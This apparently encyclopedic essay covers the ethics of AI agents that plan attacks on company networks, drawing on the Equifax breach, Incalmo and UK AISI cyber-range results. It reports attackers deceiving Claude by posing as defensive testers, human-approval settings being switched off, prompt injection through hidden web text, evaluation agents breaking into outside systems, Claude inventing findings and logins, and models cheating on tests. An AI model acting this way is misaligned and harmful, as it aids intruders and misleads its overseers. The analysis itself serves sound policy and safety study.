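# The ethics of AI agents that plan attacks on company networks

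## What attack-planning agents are and why they raise an ethical problem

An attack-planning agent is an AI system that chooses and orders the steps of an intrusion across several machines and directs other software to carry them out. The planner is now usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies run these agents against their own networks to find weaknesses before criminals do, and criminals run them to rob others. Both uses are recent. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) dates the commercial launch of Amazon's security-testing agent to March 2026, and the first documented case of a language model running a whole ransomware operation (locking a victim's data and demanding payment to release it) to July.

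Attack-planning agents raise an ethical problem because the same software can be used to provide a security service or commit a crime. The difference depends on who runs it, against whose machines and with whose permission. The people who build, publish and sell the agent decide some of this in advance, often without knowing who will use it.

### One intrusion from start to finish

Equifax is one of the three large American credit bureaus, which collect information about people's borrowing and sell it to lenders. Like most company networks, Equifax's had a few machines that faced the internet and many more behind them, including the databases that held the valuable records. In 2017 intruders got from the internet-facing machines to those databases. The most detailed official account of their route is *Data Protection* (2018), a report to the US Congress by the Government Accountability Office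 (GAO), based largely on Equifax's own documents and interviews.

On 8 March 2017 a US government team publicised a flaw in a common package for building web applications. Two days later unidentified people scanned Equifax's systems and found the flaw on the server behind its online dispute portal, where consumers contest errors in their credit reports. They confirmed that they could run commands there but took nothing. On 13 May attackers returned to the portal and began to search. They found a store of personal data that also held unencrypted usernames and passwords, and used those logins to get from the portal's three databases into 48 unrelated ones. They ran about 9,000 queries, copied the results out in small portions that looked like ordinary web traffic, and stayed for about 76 days before anyone noticed.

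Finding the data seems to have taken much of that time. In a February 2020 press release, *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that four members of the Chinese military spent several weeks learning how the databases were laid out and searching them for personal information.

The chain from the portal to the stored logins to the 48 databases is an attack path, the series of steps that leads from a first foothold in a network to the attacker's goal. None of the steps was unusual. The warning about the flaw went to an out-of-date mailing list, and a later scan missed the vulnerable server. A device that should have inspected outgoing traffic could not read the encrypted part because someone had let a digital certificate expire. Nothing separated the databases from one another, and the passwords were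 stored unprotected. In *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), the Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee called the breach "entirely preventable".

A company can hire people to find a path through its network before an attacker does. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. A red team is a group hired to attack an organisation as a real adversary would, usually across many machines and with a specific goal. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) use Equifax to show why the whole path matters, since a red team might have revealed how an unpatched server and some stored passwords combined to give access to the data, and therefore which repairs were urgent. People want to automate these exercises mainly because they require expensive specialists.

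Attacking a company's network is legitimate only with permission, even if the attacker means well. Formosa, Wilson and Richards (2021), in *A principlist framework for cybersecurity ethics*, describe the case of Randal Schwartz, a system administrator at Intel who ran a password-cracking program on company accounts without asking anyone. He cracked 48 of 600 passwords, including a vice president's. He was almost certainly trying to help, but a colleague reported him before he could present his findings. He was convicted of three felonies, which stayed on his record until 2007.

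### What the language model adds

Singer and colleagues describe a red team's work as a loop. The team chooses a task that might bring it closer to the goal, attempts it, reviews what it now knows and controls, and then chooses the next task. Software has long helped carry out these tasks, but choosing them was skilled human work.

Incalmo, a system from Carnegie Mellon University and the AI company Anthropic, uses a language model to choose each step of an attack in general terms, such as searching a certain server for data. Other programs translate these steps into exact commands. Some of those programs, but not all, also use language models, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Incalmo reached critical data or machines in 37 of 40 simulated networks. The researchers included a simulation of the Equifax network partly because so much about that company's breach is public.

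Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*, point to the similarity of company networks to explain why a model trained mostly on text can plan attacks well. According to industry studies, more than 90 percent of the world's thousand largest companies use Microsoft's Active Directory, which controls who may log in to what. Penetration testers therefore spend much of their time recognising familiar mistakes in unfamiliar networks, and language models are at their best when recognising patterns.

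A language model on its own only produces text. To attack a network, it needs a harness, the software that lets it use tools and act on other systems. Different people often make the model and the harness, and either can change without the other, so it matters which one makes an agent dangerous. Singer and colleagues found that their harness made more difference than the size of the model, and that small models did well with it. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Cochise*, built a deliberately minimal harness and concluded that its offensive capability comes from the models. This conclusion is convenient for them because they are releasing a harness, but it also fits a trend they describe, in which simple harnesses around stronger models have replaced elaborate earlier ones. Weaker models still gain from an elaborate harness, but the strongest models now supply more of the capability themselves,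 so arguably more of the responsibility falls on whoever trained them.

Technology that can serve both protection and harm is called dual-use. *Cybersecurity, Ethics, and Collective Responsibility*, an Oxford University Press book, applies the term to computer technology in general, which can bring great benefits and do great harm. That definition is broad enough to include a web browser. In the stricter sense, a dual-use technology can serve either purpose with little or no change to the technology itself, and an attack-planning agent fits this definition almost perfectly. An honest tester would have taken the same route through Equifax's network as a thief, and would have differed only in writing a report at the end instead of copying the data.

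### Behaviour, impact and users

Security tools have always been dual-use, so being dual-use does not by itself make agents a new ethical problem. Happe and colleagues argue that agents do raise a new problem because they have none of the three limits that older tools had: people could list what a tool might do, its settings limited what it could affect, and the skill it required limited who could use it.

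A conventional scanner gives much the same output each time it runs, but a language model's output varies, sometimes widely. When Happe and Cito ran one model five times against the same test network, it took over about 38 accounts an hour on average, with a deviation of about 20. Asking the model to explain an action is of limited help, because the explanation may be invented afterwards. A tool-maker's safety review can also go out of date even if the tool's code stays the same, because a user can plug in a newer and more capable model.

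It is hard to set limits on an agent's impact because the agent is not built for a particular target. Someone who writes an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of one flaw, knows which product it affects. Happe and colleagues compare building an agent to teaching a class of students how to break in. A website under test may also contain hidden text that the model treats as an instruction to attack somebody else. In incidents that came to light in July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of outside organisations.

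Learning to break into networks competently by legitimate means once took years, and the training also taught some professional ethics. Anyone who can pay for a model by usage can now skip that training, but they also miss the ethics and the knowledge needed to judge whether the agent is doing what they intended.

Happe and colleagues concede that each of these problems has occurred before. They base their argument on what happened when only one limit was missing.

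- A fuzzer feeds malformed input to a program until something breaks, and nobody can predict what it will find. But its output is a list of faults, which harms no one by itself, and running it seriously takes the sort of infrastructure that defenders have.
- Nessus, a scanner that checks machines for known weaknesses, can have catastrophic effects on the delicate control systems of a power plant. Few people can get near those systems, however, and a professional test has written rules about what to leave alone.
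- Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits, put attacks within reach of many more people. The collection is curated, though, and a human operator picks the target.

In each case the remaining limits made up for the missing one. An agent, on this argument, has none left to do so.

### A new kind of tool, or more of the same?

The older limits were looser than these comparisons suggest. Having a human choose Metasploit's targets limits misuse only if that person is honest. Low skill requirements were also a problem well before language models. GAO observed in 2018 that off-the-shelf tools are usually enough for a successful attack, and the people who first got into the Equifax portal used software obtained from an unknown source.

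Automated attacks on whole networks also predate these agents. Caldera, a free red-teaming tool from the research organisation MITRE, has a library of more than 1,000 actions and several strategies for choosing among them without human help. It is probably the best counterexample to the claim that attack-planning agents are new, but only a partial one. Its behaviour is bounded, because someone could in principle read through all of its actions beforehand. It is also of limited use to a thief, since it got almost nowhere when Singer and colleagues tried it on their simulated networks.

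Expert opinion offers some support to the other side. According to a 2021 survey cited by Happe and Cito (2025), software was unlikely to soon find its own way through something as varied as an organisation's network. Research prototypes were doing so by 2025. This shows how fast the change came, but not whether it is a change in kind.

Comparing agents with human intruders is more useful here than comparing them with tools. Human intruders have always been unpredictable in their methods and open-ended in the effects they can have. Society could tolerate this because skilled intruders were scarce, took years to train and could be sent to prison. It could tolerate tools because people could predict what they would do. An agent has much of a human's open-endedness and can be copied as easily as other software, so society can't rely on either set of limits. Each of these properties differs only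 by degree from what came before, but the combination does look new. Happe and colleagues are right that safeguards that depended on one another can no longer be assumed to hold, which is the part of their argument that matters most in practice.

They do overstate how fixed the situation is. Their description fits a capable model in an unrestricted harness that anyone can download. Incalmo already confines its planner to a set of defined tasks. A company can offer a model only to customers it has checked, and an operator can insist on approving each risky step. Each of these measures partly restores a missing limit, but each has drawbacks and someone has to choose to adopt it.

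### Who decides, and by what standard

Six parties make those decisions or are affected by them. The researcher studies what agents can do and publishes the results. The tool-maker writes the harness, and the model-maker trains the model and sets the terms of access to it. The operator chooses a network for the agent to attack and starts the agent. The network owner is responsible for the machines under attack, and may or may not have agreed to the attack. The bystander is anyone else who is harmed.

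An attack can affect many bystanders. According to the House Oversight Committee, the Equifax breach affected 148 million people, or 56 percent of American adults. Credit bureaus get their information from lenders and others, so most of these people had little say in how Equifax guarded their data. One party can also have more than one role. Anthropic was a research partner on Incalmo and made some of the models it used, and the Carnegie Mellon team both did the research and built the tool.

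To judge what these parties owe each other, Happe and colleagues begin from five principles that Formosa and colleagues adapted from medical ethics and AI ethics:

- Beneficence: use security technology to benefit people and make their lives better overall.
- Non-maleficence: do not use it to harm people intentionally or to make their lives worse overall.
- Autonomy: respect people's right to make informed decisions about how the technology affects them, which usually means getting consent.
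- Justice: promote fairness, equality and impartiality, and do not unfairly discriminate or prevent equal access.
- Explicability: keep the technology and its use understandable, and make clear who is accountable for it.

Formosa and colleagues give the principles no fixed ranking. They offer them as a way to notice what is at stake in a case, and leave people to judge how much weight each principle should have.

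Suppose a tester reports a flaw to the company that makes the software, and the company does not fix it. Publishing the flaw serves beneficence by letting users protect themselves, but it conflicts with non-maleficence because it also shows criminals where to look. Staying silent is no safer if somebody is already exploiting the flaw. Formosa and colleagues think publication may be right if users have a good alternative to switch to, the added danger is small, no contract forbids it and the tester found the flaw by justifiable means.

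Security professionals usually reduce this conflict through coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the vendor about a flaw privately and publish it once the vendor has had time to prepare a fix. This still works for a single flaw that an agent discovers, and Happe and colleagues say researchers should keep doing it. But it hardly works for the agent itself, because there is no single vendor to warn about an agent that can look for weaknesses in any network, and no patch will make the agent safe to publish.

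## Measuring what an agent can do

Whether anyone should publish or sell access to an attack-planning agent depends partly on how well it works. An agent that regularly reaches a company's databases is far more useful, both to thieves and to companies testing their own networks, than one that cannot get past the first machine. The principles of beneficence and non-maleficence concern consequences, so applying them to an agent requires some estimate of what it can do.

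Some companies have committed in advance to basing decisions on such estimates. The top level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, is "Critical". According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities*, a model is Critical if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out an entire attack on a difficult target given only a high-level goal. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for such a model, both during development and before release. If the company's estimate is too low, it releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, and if it is too high, honest testers lose a service they could have used.

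### Puzzles and ranges

The standard test of hacking skill is capture the flag, a puzzle in which the player has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Many of these puzzles are now too easy for the best models, and a test cannot rank models that all get full marks. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), no model could finish the institute's expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved them 73 percent of the time. Mythos was also the first model to complete every task in CyBench, another set of puzzles, according to *The AI Security Landscape* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association.

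Ghanem (2025) adds in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute moved away from public puzzles because they are unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing defenders' monitoring.

Short puzzles don't show how the length of an attack affects an agent's chance of completing it. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and an agent gets each one right 95 percent of the time. If it can't retry, its chance of finishing is 0.95^32, or about 19 percent. At 99 percent per step, the chance is about 72 percent. Two agents with nearly the same puzzle scores could therefore differ greatly in how often they complete an intrusion. Real agents do retry, so their success depends heavily on whether they notice that a step has failed and find another way, which short puzzles hardly test.

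A cyber range is a simulated network built for practising or measuring attacks. An agent on a range has to discover which machines exist, decide which are worth taking over and keep track of the logins it has collected. The Equifax intruders seem to have spent weeks on this sort of work.

### Incalmo and the effect of a toolkit

The 2025 Incalmo study was among the first to measure language models on whole networks. Its results are now mostly out of date, but they still show most clearly how much a score depends on the test set-up. By Anthropic's account of the first round, the researchers tested six models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. With the Incalmo toolkit, the models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four. Without it, no model completed a multi-stage attack on any of the ten, and only Claude Sonnet 3.5 copied out any files.

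Every model with the toolkit had at least partial success on the Equifax simulation, and all but one did on a simulation of the attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. None of these networks had active defences. The attacks relied on known flaws, and the researchers had built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind. Incalmo's result of nine networks out of ten therefore overstates how well it would have done on an unfamiliar network.

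In a later version of the paper, Singer and colleagues expanded the test to 40 networks. Incalmo succeeded on 37 of them and the best earlier system on 3, with both using Claude Sonnet 4 for planning. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model use. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent obtained at least one critical asset, such as the contents of one database. This standard is looser than full compromise, but it is sensible for theft because a thief rarely needs every asset.

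Anyone who had tested these models without the toolkit would have wrongly concluded that they could not attack a network. The earlier systems carried out steps incorrectly, pursued irrelevant tasks and lost track as the record of the attack grew longer. A better harness fixed much of this without changing the model.

Safeguards can also produce misleadingly low scores. Singer and colleagues could not evaluate OpenAI's newer models because the public version blocked the attacks. An evaluator has to test a model with its safeguards off to measure what it can do, although ordinary customers do not get that version. AISI now tests American models this way.

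### "The Last Ones"

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. Its attack path has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the objective as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. Evaluators let a model read and write up to 100 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt.

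In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The three complete runs raised the average to 22, and the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, a little more than half.

A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 (*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*). The newer Mythos also completed "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was not evidence that it would be bad at attacking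 industrial equipment.

In July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its planned release with open weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi completed 1 attack in 10 and averaged 17 steps. The strongest American models completed 6 and 7 in 10 and averaged 28.5 steps. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, while Kimi's were in place and did not stop it from trying. Kimi's lower score is therefore closer to what a member of the public could have obtained.

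### Repeated attempts and small samples

An attacker who can try again does not need a reliable agent. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3 and attempts are independent, the chance that five in a row all fail is 0.7^5, or about 17 percent, so the chance of at least one success is about 83 percent. With ten attempts, it is about 97 percent.

Independence means that the result of one attempt does not change the odds of the next. On a live network, a failed attempt might change those odds by alerting the owner, who then closes the gap. Failures may also have a common cause. If an agent can always break into three networks out of ten and never into the other seven, its success rate on a network picked at random is 30 percent, but five attempts on that same network are no more likely to succeed than one.

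An agent that finds an existing attack path only 30 percent of the time can be good enough for a criminal who doesn't care which company to rob, because the criminal can attack five different companies. A tester working for one company can't switch targets, and a vulnerable network will pass a single test 70 percent of the time. The agent's success rate can therefore be far too low to reassure the company that its network is secure.

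All of this assumes that the true success rate is 30 percent, but ten attempts are too few to establish that. The standard exact 95 percent interval for 3 successes in 10 runs from about 7 to 65 percent. The chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 29 percent at the bottom of that interval and over 99 percent at the top.

Comparisons between models have the same problem. One version of Mythos Preview succeeded 3 times and the other 6, but if both had the same long-run success rate of a little under half, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The evidence for rapid progress is much stronger than this one comparison because it comes from many models and tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7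 months since late 2024. AISI's estimate the previous November had been 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

### Harder ranges

By the end of 2026 AISI had three better-protected ranges. In "Doing Life" the model starts inside a small company network with antivirus software on every machine and a 23-step attack path. In "Doing Life Advanced" the model starts outside, with no login and only one deliberately vulnerable website to attack. The machines in this version are patched and the accounts have fewer privileges.

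AISI built the hardest range, "Zero Energy", with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its security design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that nobody had planted a route through it. The models had to gain administrative control of the part of the network that held a fictional company's research.

The table gives the number of complete attacks on each range, with 95 percent intervals calculated in the same way as before.

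| Range | Model | Complete attacks | Interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Doing Life | Claude Mythos 5 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Doing Life Advanced | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
| Doing Life Advanced | Claude Mythos 5 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
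| Zero Energy | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 0 of 12 | 0–26% |
| Zero Energy | Claude Mythos 5 | 0 of 12 | 0–26% |

The first four rows are not enough to tell the two models apart. AISI judged them comparable in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), but cautioned that so few attempts cannot rule out modest differences, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*. Even rough equality matters because Kimi K3.1 Pro has open weights and Mythos 5 does not. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin (2026) in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

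Chance does not plausibly explain the difference between models on Zero Energy, because the intervals for the two OpenAI models that solved it are far from those for the models that did not. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

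How the models succeeded may matter more than how quickly. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. By contrast, Incalmo's planner could only combine known techniques, which a defender could in principle have listed beforehand.

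### Why the scores may overstate the danger

The ranges have no defenders trying to stop an attack. On The Last Ones, nobody monitored the network, and models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. Models also had access to the network from the start and a planted route to find. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once somebody had given it access.

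Zero Energy answers some of these objections, because it had no planted route and its machines ran automatic protection. But it had no security team to respond, so, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, the result doesn't indicate whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or cause damage on a live network. A mistake in AISI's set-up also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, so in effect they started with a foothold. AISI plans to run separate tests starting outside and inside the network.

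Other differences from a real company are harder to interpret. AISI turned off a set of Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation, and this made the attack easier. The network had no cloud services or real users, which gave the models less to search through but also removed many of the mistakes that intruders usually exploit.

Sceptics have questioned the publicity around Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites the argument that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. This makes Mythos look less exceptional but doesn't make either model less capable.

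How much the lack of defenders matters depends on the target. An undefended range is a poor model of a well-run bank, but it is fairly close to Equifax in 2017, where nobody noticed the intruders for about 76 days. Attackers can choose to target companies like that.

### Why they may understate it

AISI describes its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". More computing power, a better harness or a person steering the agent could improve them. The models also had no internet access, which a real intruder would have. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens, which a criminal can pay for.

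Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that evaluating models in isolation significantly understates the risk, because attackers use a model together with a harness and tools. Booz Allen is a consultancy with a business interest in cyber defence, so it benefits from alarm about attacks, but the Incalmo results support its argument.

No range covers every skill. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security evaluator Irregular, reports that the model solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios. The same model failed every attempt on Zero Energy. Each result alone would give a very different picture of the model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer model found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. A range built around known flaws doesn't measure that ability, although an attacker could use such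 a flaw against companies that had installed every available update.

Over two weeks, AISI staff used several leading models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of the institute's own research platform, and they found and fixed several real ones. This shows that the skill is not confined to artificial networks, but it does not show that a model could have carried out a full intrusion, because staff were involved and the task was only to find faults.

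Scoring rules can raise or lower a result. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time. On METR's general task suite, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if attempts to cheat counted as failures, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. If they counted as successes, it was more than 270 hours, well beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Cheating also affects cyber tests. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) describes AISI's finding that all five models it evaluated took forbidden shortcuts. An unexpected route through a network should count as a success because a real attacker could use it too, but an answer found in the test's own files should not, since it is useless outside the test.

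The scores probably overstate the chance that one attempt against a well-defended company would succeed, and understate what determined attackers could do with the same model over several months. The second error matters more when deciding whether to release the model, because release gives it to people who will improve the harness, repeat the attempt and look for easier targets.

### What a score can support in an ethical argument

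One complete attack shows that an agent can carry one out under the test's conditions. After April 2026, a developer with a model as strong as Mythos Preview could no longer call an autonomous attack on a weakly defended network unforeseeable. This supports a duty to take precautions, even though nobody knows the exact success rate.

An agent's failure is weaker evidence of what it can do than its success. An agent that fails all 12 attempts could still have a true success rate of about one in four, and the Incalmo models went from almost no success to succeeding on nine out of ten networks when they got better tools. A developer who cites a low score as a reason to release a model without safeguards should therefore show that the evaluators used a strong harness and a large budget. Even then, the argument applies only to the tools available at the time. This is a serious weakness for open-weight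 models, because the developer cannot withdraw them when somebody writes a better harness.

A range score alone cannot predict how many companies criminals will rob, because that also depends on how many people would misuse the agent, whom they would attack, how often defenders would catch them and how many could have done the same without it. A score also cannot settle whether an agent does more good than harm, because the ability to find an attack path is useful to honest testers as well as criminals. Singer and colleagues released Incalmo because they believed it would help defenders more than attackers.

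## Weighing the gain to defenders against the gain to attackers

The Incalmo researchers' belief that their tool would help defenders more than attackers is a forecast, and nobody has measured either side of it. Happe (2025), in *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, reviewed papers on 15 early prototypes and found four main arguments for building such agents:

- Attackers already have the technology.
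- An agent only continues a long line of security tools.
- Defenders must prepare for attackers who use agents.
- Agents make testing affordable for organisations that cannot pay for it now.

The arguments about existing attackers and earlier tools are claims that a new agent adds little harm, while those about preparation and cost are claims that it brings a benefit. A builder needs both kinds of argument, because an agent with a large benefit can still do more harm than good.

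### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could do without it. Suppose criminals would rob 100 companies a year with the tools they have now, and 104 once a new agent is available. The marginal risk is four robberies a year, even if the criminals use the new agent for 60 of the 104. Counting all 60 would overstate the agent's harm by a factor of 15.

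People who excuse an agent's release on the grounds that attackers could already use a free alternative often forget that the same reasoning applies to benefits. If honest testers could do the same work with that alternative, the new agent adds little for them either.

The argument that attackers already have the technology depends entirely on marginal risk, meaning how much more dangerous the agent's release makes them. Someone who makes this argument can accept that criminals will use the agent and still deny that releasing it makes them more dangerous. The argument that the agent makes security testing affordable does not depend on marginal risk, because a cheap test is just as useful to a small company whether or not criminals have an equivalent tool.

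Estimating marginal risk requires some idea of what attackers can already do. Security companies and one AI developer have published several cases since late 2025.

### What attackers have done with agents

Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it that November. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The report does not set out the evidence for Anthropic's attribution of the campaign to China.

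Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours trying to get into a system, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The percentage measures the amount of work and is little guide to who was in charge. People chose the targets, decided when to move from scouting to attacking, and approved the use of stolen logins and the final choice of data to take. They got Claude to cooperate by posing as employees of security firms doing defensive tests. They also had to check its results, because it exaggerated some findings and invented others, including logins that did not work.

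In July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig reported what it considered the first ransomware operation that a language model had run from start to finish (Paganini, 2026, *JADEPUFFER*). Sysdig named the attacker JadePuffer. The agent broke into a server, stole logins, moved to a second machine, encrypted more than 1,300 records and wrote its own ransom note. When one login failed, it fixed the problem in 31 seconds.

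Happe and colleagues overstate the agent's role when they describe this operation as performed entirely by a language model. CyberScoop, which interviewed Sysdig's Michael Clark, reports that the agent did not carry out every step. According to a Ukrainian account of the interview, *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини* (Сизов, 2026), a person set up and directed the operation, provided its servers and chose the victim. Somebody had also stolen the login for the victim's database in an earlier intrusion and supplied it to the operation. Sysdig has not named the victim, and Silicon Canals reports no established link between JadePuffer and any known ransomware group or government.

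Also in July, the security company Hunt.io reported an intrusion at Thailand's Ministry of Finance. The Record's account, *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*, is based on hundreds of files that the attackers had left publicly accessible on their own server. They had used Hermes, a free agent from the AI company Nous Research, and had turned off the setting that makes it wait for a person's approval. The agent explored the ministry's network, searched files and looked for ways to gain more control. Hunt.io could not establish how the attackers first got in, so nobody outside the operation knows how much people did before the agent took over. Hunt.io found evidence of access to several systems but no sign of stolen data. It named no group, though several clues suggested that the operators spoke Chinese. The ministry had not acknowledged the intrusion when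 The Record asked about it.

In October the security company CrowdStrike warned that low-skilled hackers were likely to become much more dangerous over the following 12 months. Geller (2026), in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*, reports that CrowdStrike had studied four attackers, two with sophisticated harnesses and two with simple ones. The two with simple harnesses still broke into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike concluded that the main limit on such campaigns is the money to pay for model use, and that engineering skill matters less.

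People were still involved in attacks later in the year. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes a ransomware attack that the security company Bitdefender wrote up in November. Some parts of the attack showed a person at the keyboard, while others showed an agent working by itself.

All these reports come from companies with something to sell. As Silicon Canals points out, firms that sell AI security products benefit from a dramatic reading of JadePuffer, while model makers benefit from a mild one. The cases are also a skewed sample. Hunt.io learned of the Thai intrusion because the attackers left their server open, and more careful attackers may have escaped notice. No report estimates how many of the intrusions would have happened without an agent, and marginal risk can't be measured without that estimate.

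### Do attackers already have the technology?

Some attackers clearly have access to AI agents already. In a case investigated by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the attacker used Hermes, which is free, and ran it mainly with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), a machine-written summary in a database of AI incidents, adds that Western AI services had refused the offensive tasks. Their refusals may have inconvenienced this attacker, but they did not prevent the attacks.

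Happe cites Rad, who argues more generally that restrictions on dual-use technology can harm honest users more than criminals, because criminals can buy an equivalent on black markets that law-abiding people will not use.

The gain to attackers is hard to weigh because attackers vary widely in skill. A state-backed espionage group has had skilled intruders for years, while the low-skilled hackers in CrowdStrike's warning are dangerous only because agents now supply the skill. A release can therefore help the beginners a great deal while adding almost nothing to what the espionage group can do.

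The substitute also has to be about as good. The espionage group took the trouble to deceive Claude in 2025 although it could have downloaded other models and run them without safeguards. This suggests that it found the alternatives worse, or at least less convenient. The gap was still large for some tasks in late 2026. On AISI's Zero Energy range, GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeded and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, never did. A developer who released a model as strong as Astra as a free download could not honestly say that attackers already had one as good.

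The argument has a further problem when many developers rely on it, because each release becomes part of the baseline that developers use to justify the next. Suppose ten developers release agents one after another, and each agent lets criminals do $3 million more harm than the one before. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they have added $30 million of harm.

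Developers can argue that if one company held back, its competitors would still offer these agents, and its own honest users would lose a useful product. This is a fair defence of one company's decision but a poor one of the industry's conduct, since the companies could do better by agreeing on limits.

CrowdStrike's finding about simple harnesses is the best support for the argument. If a basic harness is enough, publishing another of ordinary quality probably changes little. The argument is much weaker for a harness or model clearly better than what people can already download.

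### Another tool in a long line

Security professionals have published attack tools for decades. In 2025 Happe compared harnesses with free programs that automate one general attack technique, and argued that people could release harnesses the same way. The espionage campaign offers some support for this comparison, because the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source testing tools. The code it wrote itself mostly connected those tools to Claude.

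Attack tools were already easy to get, but a lack of skill in combining them limited their use. An agent supplies that skill, so its use of familiar tools is little reassurance.

Existing practice is also less permissive than the argument suggests. Red teams use command-and-control software to direct machines they have already broken into. Happe notes that vendors of commercial versions, such as Cobalt Strike, often run background checks on buyers, although free alternatives exist. At least some sellers of earlier tools thought these checks were worthwhile even when criminals could get the technology elsewhere.

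Happe replied in 2025 that greater autonomy calls for precautions, such as having a person approve dangerous actions, but not for secrecy. Requiring approval protects outsiders from an honest user's accidents but does not stop a thief from using the agent, because the thief can approve the theft. Happe and colleagues acknowledged this limit a year later.

The comparison with earlier tools carries some weight, because people who accept the publication of Metasploit should, in fairness, be able to explain why they object to an agent. One explanation is that the agent lacks the limits that made Metasploit tolerable. Without evidence that the agent adds little to what criminals can do, the comparison shows only that the security industry is used to taking this kind of risk.

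### Preparing defenders

Researchers who build an agent in a laboratory can learn which steps it gets wrong, what traces it leaves and which protections stop it. They can also give warning. The first Incalmo paper appeared in January 2025, about eight months before Anthropic detected the espionage campaign.

A critic would answer that such research helps create the threat it is meant to prepare companies for. Attackers can use a published agent at once, while each company that learns an attack is possible still has to organise its own defence.

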